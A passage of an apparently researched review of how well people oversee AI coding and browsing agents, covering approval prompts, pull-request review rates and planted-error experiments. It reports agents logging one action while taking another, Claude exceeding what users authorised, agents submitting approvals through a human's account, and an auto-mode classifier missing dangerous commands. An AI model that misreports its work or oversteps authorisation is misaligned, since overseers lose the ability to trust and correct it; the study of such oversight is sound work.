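However, these are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not publish how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. At the reported rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but more seriously harmful sessions in total. If the same number of sessions were flagged in each mode, manual approval would be clearly worse.

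The users also differed, because in May and June people had to opt in to auto mode. Those who opted in may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt, because a standing rule already allowed them. In those cases, the harm came from a permission the user gave weeks earlier, not from a failure to read a prompt.

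Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the comparison to justify the new default and sells models designed for long unattended work. It says business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic's interest does not make the counts wrong, but the company chose which ones to publish, and outsiders cannot examine the sessions.

### Two readings of the same logs

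Anthropic argues that experienced users who stop approving individual steps may still be overseeing the agent, by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A less comforting possibility is that they have mostly stopped checking and interrupt only when they happen to notice a problem.

Some evidence supports the first reading. Experienced users interrupt more, and users reject plans often enough to show that they engage with large decisions. Software also suits this kind of supervision, because a programmer who ignores 40 steps can still run tests and read the final changes. If this reading is right, users are shifting their attention from steps to outcomes, as research on automation predicts.

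The rise in interruptions does not by itself show that people object more often. Someone who approves each step can stop an unwanted action by refusing it, but once approval prompts are off, they can stop it only by interrupting.

Anthropic also plots automatic approval and interruptions separately against experience, and does not say how often people interrupt when automatic approval is on. For example, if 40% of experienced users' turns ran on automatic approval, and people interrupted 5% of those and about 12% of the rest, the overall rate would still be about 9%. The people who had kept the approval prompts would then be interrupting most often.

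Turn length doesn't establish whether anyone was watching either, and the logs don't record it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and many people probably stay at the screen that long. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

A company could reduce the uncertainty about how well users watch agents by publishing how often users interrupt just before or after a step that later turns out to be harmful, or how often they open the changed files before accepting the work. The planted-command experiment that Anthropic published with the August data tested people who were answering permission prompts, so it does not show how well people watch an agent that never asks for permission.

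### Figures from OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about how users behave. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent answers approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. Most actions take place in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and need no approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the few actions that do, and sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. The 99% approval rate reveals little about how many dangerous actions the reviewing agent catches, just as the 97% figure reveals little about how many Claude Code's users catch.

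According to The Next Web, OpenAI's later paper *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that active Codex users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. Requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold. These figures, all from OpenAI, suggest that people are delegating longer tasks, which leaves more to check at the end.

### Merged without a human reviewer

In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Much of the research on how people review these pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 written by agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies them by bot accounts, labels and other traces in the code's history. Researchers mostly study a subset of 33,596 pull requests,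 from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), because it includes review comments. Codex wrote 65% of that subset and Claude Code about 1%, so averages across the subset largely describe Codex in the first half of 2025.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of these pull requests, merged or not. Only AI agents reviewed another 23%, and a human took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. People probably read more than 16%, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if a maintainer had read it all and approved it silently.

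In repositories where the dataset had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a human visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In the other repositories, the figure for agent-written pull requests works out to about 10%. Low human involvement therefore seems to have more to do with the project than with whether an agent wrote the code.

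About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. A request to fix a failed test shows that someone was supervising the work, but that person may have read only the test result.

A later study suggests that review has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge agents' pull requests also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

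Much of this review came from the person who had set the agent to work. For each project, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who had reviewed its merged pull requests over the whole agent era, from about May 2025, and then averaged the projects:

| Humans who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
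| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is well above 12% because it includes the early months and gives small projects as much weight as large ones. The second row can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the agent counts as an author or a tool. If it is the author, the person who ran it is a separate reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than human code. If it is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and only about 25% of agents' pull requests involved anyone else, compared with 48% of human ones. Treating the agent as a tool seems safer for judging oversight, since someone who wrote the instructions may not notice what they left out. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) also found that a single person usually oversees an agent's pull request.

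Amplifying's more recent *Coding Agents* (2026) found that in May and early June 2026, 44.3% of merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 12%, because Amplifying doesn't count a review by the pull request's author. But its sample has only 230 pull requests, so chance could move the figure by about six points either way. Its results for individual agents, from 33.3% reviewed for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, are even less certain because they come from an average of 38 pull requests each.

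Some maintainers are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from both in five repositories, where an agent called Devin wrote almost all the agent pull requests. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, maintainers merged about 95% of both kinds. Without such an approval, they merged 12% of the ag出ents' pull requests and 61% of the human ones, though most of those human pull requests were merged by their own authors. In one project, crewAI, an agent proposed deleting two lines and nobody approved the change. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion, got an approval in seven minutes and merged it seven minutes after that.

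### Do repeat reviewers check less?

People could be reviewing less carefully even as the review rate rises. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate* by comparing the first and second halves of the reviews by 400 people in AIDev, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. These rates are far below 97% partly because many reviews contain only comments, with no approval or refusal.

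Requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 5.6% in the last tenth, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers did not become more lenient about all code, since approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since it deserves more approvals and gives a reviewer less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which makes general improvement in the agents a less likely explanation.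 However, reviewers might also learn with experience which tasks an agent does well and give it more of those.

People also took longer to respond. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time when nobody was looking at the code, so the increase could just as easily reflect a growing backlog as slower reading. Another study suggests that reviewers put more effort into AI-written code. It covered 278,790 review conversations and found, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

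The trends in Agarwal and colleagues' study and Yu's study could both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between them. More of the agents' pull requests could be getting a human review while experienced reviewers examine each one less closely. To find out, researchers would need to know which pull requests contained errors and whether the reviewers caught them.

### What the repository records leave out

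Public records often don't show that an agent wrote the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which examines code that sets up servers and networks, counts 27,842 pull requests from "silent" agents, which don't disclose their involvement, and 10,779 from agents that do. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the silent agents' pull requests and 76.3% of the disclosed ones. If other kinds of code are similar, studies that rely on labels miss most agent-written changes, and the changes they miss are merged more often than the ones they count.

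Some teams have stopped using pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta in which developers review changes inside their conversations with agents. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and that 33 people had made 570 changes there by mid-September 2026. Researchers who count pull requests can't see how carefully those people review.

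A recorded approval may not be a person's decision either. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London financial software company where Manji is technical lead and ran many Claude Code sessions through a personal GitHub account. The company required approval from an account other than the author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding routine bot updates, met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision, and others were left to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which, and GitHub shows them all as approvals by Manji.

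The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but agents were involved in some of those reviews too. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer checked the findings before posting. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff is the list of changed lines). Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data.

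The 27% comes from one small company, so it can't be applied to others. But the case shows that a logged approval can leave out the conditions attached to it. Just after the study period, the engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

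## Experiments with coding agents: how many planted errors people catch

Researchers plant errors to measure how many of them people catch, which usage logs can't show. In 2026, Anthropic tested people who were answering a coding agent's permission prompts, and a university team tested people who had just received an agent's finished code.

### One dangerous command among harmless prompts

Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, each had one dangerous command among their permission prompts. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier used in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

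Anthropic published these totals and the number of cases in which the tester and the classifier disagreed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked nearly every command that people refused. People refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which limits how much protection a person would add as a second layer.

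A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment, but Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in everyday use. If the testers had refused prompts at that rate without reading them, they would have stopped about 32 of the dangerous commands. They stopped 143, so at least some testers were probably reading the prompts.

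An earlier test of auto mode gives a rough guide to the classifier's performance. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do stop actions of this kind. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request.

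### Low stakes and an interested sponsor

The testers had little to lose by approving a bad command, because deleting files from a workspace built for a study has few consequences. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, weighed an action's possible consequences and whether they could undo it. Some testers may therefore have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway, and counting refusals doesn't distinguish them from testers who never read it. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish the coding task.

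Higher stakes would probably raise the detection rate, but are unlikely to raise it to the classifier's level. In the study of warnings on a bank's website described earlier, people who had entered their own passwords had about twice the odds of turning back as all participants. If real stakes doubled the odds of refusal here too, people would catch about 24% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also had the same commercial interest in this result as in its comparison of flagged sessions, and it did not publish the commands. Outsiders therefore can't judge how obvious the dangers were, or whether the commands resembled the ones the classifier is designed to block. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that people who must constantly approve actions will not do so safely, but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent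 confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page hijack an agent.

### Fewer refusals as prompts accumulate

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Research on automation predicts this kind of decline. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline either, since testers had equally little to lose throughout a session. After 50 prompts, they refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind.

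But repetition may not be the only cause of the decline. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the people who click fastest. They had also seen 50 harmless requests in a row, so habituation, the low-prevalence effect and complacency could each explain the result.

An experimenter could separate these causes by varying how often the agent made visible mistakes while keeping the number of prompts the same. Anthropic did not do this, so its experiment supports the prediction about repeated prompts but can't separately test the prediction that people check a more reliable agent less.

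### Finished code that passes its checks

Refusing a command takes one click, but finding a mistake in finished code may require a test that nobody asked for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, including Pattie Maes, studied how well people find such mistakes. Maes argued for delegating to agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI: eight students and four working professionals. Interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been doing well. One examined an AI's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was "doing a good job". Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One interviewee started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not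 exist.

These accounts shaped the main study. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming because they could judge objectively whether the code was right. They included both visible and hidden failures to see whether people would check without a warning.

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The order varied between participants. The agent edited the file without asking for permission. Participants could then read the code, change it, run it with their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could move on. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

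Code with a silent defect passed these checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
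| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build class rosters | Dropped members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The overall figure could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of defects. It also can't be compared directly with the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, because these participants examined a whole file rather than answering a stream of prompts.

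Faults were also far more common than they would be in most real work, since the agent's first attempt was wrong in two tasks out of three. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would catch fewer defects if most of the code were correct. But programmers may be more careful with code they will have to maintain. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have deserved more checking.

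### Where the checking broke down

Few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used messages to the agent, test runs and edits to trace how far each participant got. The 43 defects that remained in the code fall into five groups:

- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
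- In 23, the participant checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, the participant produced a result that exposed the defect and did not realise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

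About two-thirds of the failures therefore happened before the participant had tested any specific requirement. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds, and rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. To catch the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero, or spot the mistake by reading the code.

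Participants recognised the problem in 30 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence of a defect. Deciding what to test was harder. Some left that decision to the agent too, and one participant asked it to write the tests and then ran them. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user must also check whether they capture what was wanted. For instance, if the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, it may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass.

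### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a user's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the work is correct.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar problem in an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, all with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating a condition that the function's result must meet. Half the assertions were wrong. For example, one rejected a correct answer if the input contained duplicates.

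Programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct and caught 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both. Adding a plain-language explanation did not improve their judgement overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of how confident they felt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 participants each fixed one of two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they fixed the defect. These ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, since someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

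Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, since someone who finds one also has to repair the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the remaining defects.

Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62%, against 43% for those who missed it). They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, so counting clicks and keystrokes to measure oversight in a product could misclassify careful reading as inattention. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they missed it.

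Participants with more Python skill fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that people find errors because they understand the work, and that practice in delegating may not replace this understanding. Beginners missed more defects but were no less confident than the others.

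### What a visible failure changes

In theory, seeing an AI fail makes people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that renewed attention fades quickly. The difference remained statistically significant after they adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

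Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before that round's visible failure and 40% of those they met afterwards, so a visible failure made almost no difference overall. If alertness had simply faded after a failure, detection should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Something else about those six people or their tasks may have lowered it.

The published counts also differ by one fix. A rate of 40% among the 35 cases after a visible failure means 14 fixes, but the counts split by timing add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the group with a correct task in between, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

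Learning about their own mistakes may have helped participants for longer. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checking in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but more of their checks targeted a specific requirement in the second (63%, up from 50%). After failing a task that seemed to have gone well, one participant suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly from then on.

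Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone in the study received the feedback. Still, the result fits the prediction that people improve when they learn about errors, and the improvement appeared over a whole round rather than just the next task. In everyday use, people may learn about the silent defects they miss only weeks later, or never.

### Suggestion tools and agents compared

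To test whether delegation itself reduces checking, researchers need to give people comparable tasks with different tools. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe in *Code with Me or for Me?* as the first such controlled study. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, but had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files and run code by itself. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with the company that makes OpenHands.

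Students completed 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. The 12.5 minutes includes reading the agent's output and writing the next instruction, but not waiting while the agent worked. The agent also took over routine work, such as installing the right software, so the shorter time does not necessarily mean that students checked less.

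To check Copilot's work, students always ran the code themselves. With OpenHands, they tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed, and one had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, but this result was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues planted no errors, so we can't tell from their study which tool led people to miss more of them. Students working with the agent did not reach a correct solution on 40% of tasks, but the paper does not report how many of them thought they had. If an agent makes fewer errors but its users catch a smaller share of them, the number left uncaught could rise or fall.

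More recently, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand the code they submit. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, they asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that wrote changes into their files for them to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The chatbot gave less help than most suggestion tools do, which probably made the contrast larger than it would be between two commercial products.

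Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to add features without the agent. Agent users who reviewed and accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next instruction. These groups were small and overlapping, and the students who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

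Balepur and colleagues planted no errors, and understanding code is different from catching errors in it. But people who don't know what their code does will find it harder to decide what to test, and most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed at that step. Some students said they saw no need to review the changes because they could preview the web page. This fits the prediction that attention shifts from steps to outcomes, and so does OpenHands users' habit of asking the agent to run the code and report back.

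People don't always read carefully when they use suggestion tools, either. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 55 students in a university programming course used a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. The tool occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit what the student was trying to do, such as one that decreased a counter that should have increased. Students who accepted suggestions more often by pressing Tab also accepted more of these planted lines (a correlation of 0.73).

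Part of this correlation is automatic, because people who accept more suggestions overall will tend to accept more bad ones. The study gives no overall detection rate to compare with those for agents. Students who ran their code more often also tended to accept more of the bad lines. They may have been accepting suggestions quickly and relying on test runs to expose mistakes. If so, they were already judging outcomes rather than steps while using a suggestion tool.

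Other people do read what an agent gives them. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of creativity in programming, 16 participants had an AI write their solution. Eleven of them spent the verification stage examining the code by hand to check its quality and whether it followed the approach they had in mind. AI help had let participants finish the earlier stages sooner, which left more time for checking. Delegation can free up time for review, at least when people have a fixed period to work in and nothing else to do.

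Records of real work are less encouraging. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of programmers' sessions with coding agents, code changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of changes that a person and an agent wrote together, according to an automated scanner. Less human checking could be part of the reason, but people may also be more likely to leave the coding to an agent when security matters less.

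## Experiments with agents that book, buy and search

A programmer can test an agent's code by running it, but someone whose agent has booked a hotel can only compare the booking with what they wanted or repeat the search. Review therefore depends largely on how well people can find errors by reading what the agent shows them.

### What the agent shows its user

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser. The user types a request, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. As it works, the agent adds a line of text for each action and takes regular screenshots, which the user can open from the relevant line. The user can also watch the browser live or take it over. The agent asks for approval before an irreversible action, such as a payment. When it finishes, it writes a summary with its answer.

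In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried out nine agents and found three common layouts for showing their work. Some agents linked each step to a screenshot, some placed their log inside a recording with a slider, and some offered only a replay of screenshots. Most ran a whole task without asking the user whether the work so far was right. When they paused, it was usually because they needed something, such as a password or payment details.

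The agent writes its own log, so a mistake can appear there as a success. Zhou and colleagues also watched eight people use three agents, and the most common agent error was logging one action but taking another. In a travel task, the log showed a click on July 4th, the correct date, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

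In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got these results:

| Task | Wrong results | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a cart | 1 of 9 | The log misreported what was in the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
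| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price it could not find |

These figures combine how often the agent made errors with how often the person missed them. The aquarium task comes closest to giving a detection rate. The agent estimated the child's price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them then found the correct answer.

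In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, but the cart contained only two. The participant checked the order by reading the log and believed it, but looking at the cart would have exposed the error.

Others saw a warning sign and carried on, including one who noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the traces long and repetitive. Because the agent was slow, many wanted to do something else while it worked, which would leave them a long trace to read when they came back.

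### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

The second study tested three shorter displays, each linked to annotated screenshots:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to the evidence.
- The specification display listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

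Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one, and the full trace was always available. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
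| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have been paired with the hardest ones. But participants' explanations suggest the display mattered too. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

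A flowchart shows which steps an agent took but not how well it carried them out. For the aquarium question, a sensible chart would show the agent opening the website, finding the prices, multiplying them by four visits and comparing the total with the cost of passes. The chart would look the same if the agent had guessed the child's price. Reviewing the process did help when a step was missing. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, although the task required it to.

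The mere presence of evidence also reassured people, and some did not open all the screenshots. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. But others found it hard to relate a list of requirements to what the agent had done, and participants returned to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other two displays.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

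For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers prepared these marks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

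| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 54% of the wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. They rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole difference in accuracy. The counts of wrong answers caught can be calculated from the published averages.

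With so few participants, the time saving is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval is consistent with no effect. The interval for the rise in confidence among people who missed an error only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this rise. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of them. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

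People would probably catch fewer errors in everyday use. These participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort for a low-stakes task outside the study.

### When the user's criteria change

Measuring a detection rate requires a fixed standard for what counts as an error, but participants in the first study often changed theirs. Some added menu items after seeing what was available. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". This participant may have sensibly judged the omission to be minor, or may have wanted to avoid more work.

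Other criteria came up only during the task. Three participants noticed that aquarium prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third weekend prices. The agent also had to decide whether to assume that the family lived in Washington State, whose residents pay less. It consistently assumed that they did on a children's museum site that listed all prices on one page, but assumed that they did not on the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box. Only two participants noticed the aquarium assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

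### Letting users edit the plan and the actions

If people trust work they have not examined, involving them more in it might help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind current ones. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

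| Share of correct results | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

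User involvement did not consistently improve accuracy. It helped in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could change the agent's actions were more likely to end up with a correct trip, but more than three-quarters of them still did not. Editing could damage a plan that was already good, as it did in the alarm task. The small drop in accuracy in the flight task was not statistically significant.

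He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the six original plans were flawed. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about as often as the good ones. They trusted the flawed plans 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group, and the good plans 81% to 97% of the time.

Some of the flaws were technical, which may make this result look worse than it is. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, although the system could perform only one action per step. A tutorial explained this rule, but someone who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong with the plan.

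Letting people edit plans made them less confident in the plans but did not make their trust more accurate, even though 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the new interface made people more confident. Working on a plan may draw attention to what could go wrong, while a neat list of ticks suggests that someone has already checked.

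### Options that users never see

Users can easily spot a wrong date by opening the booking, but the booking doesn't show whether the agent passed over a better hotel. In Zhou and colleagues' study of eight people, two of the five missed errors involved hotels. In one example, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants could not easily say whether that was wrong.

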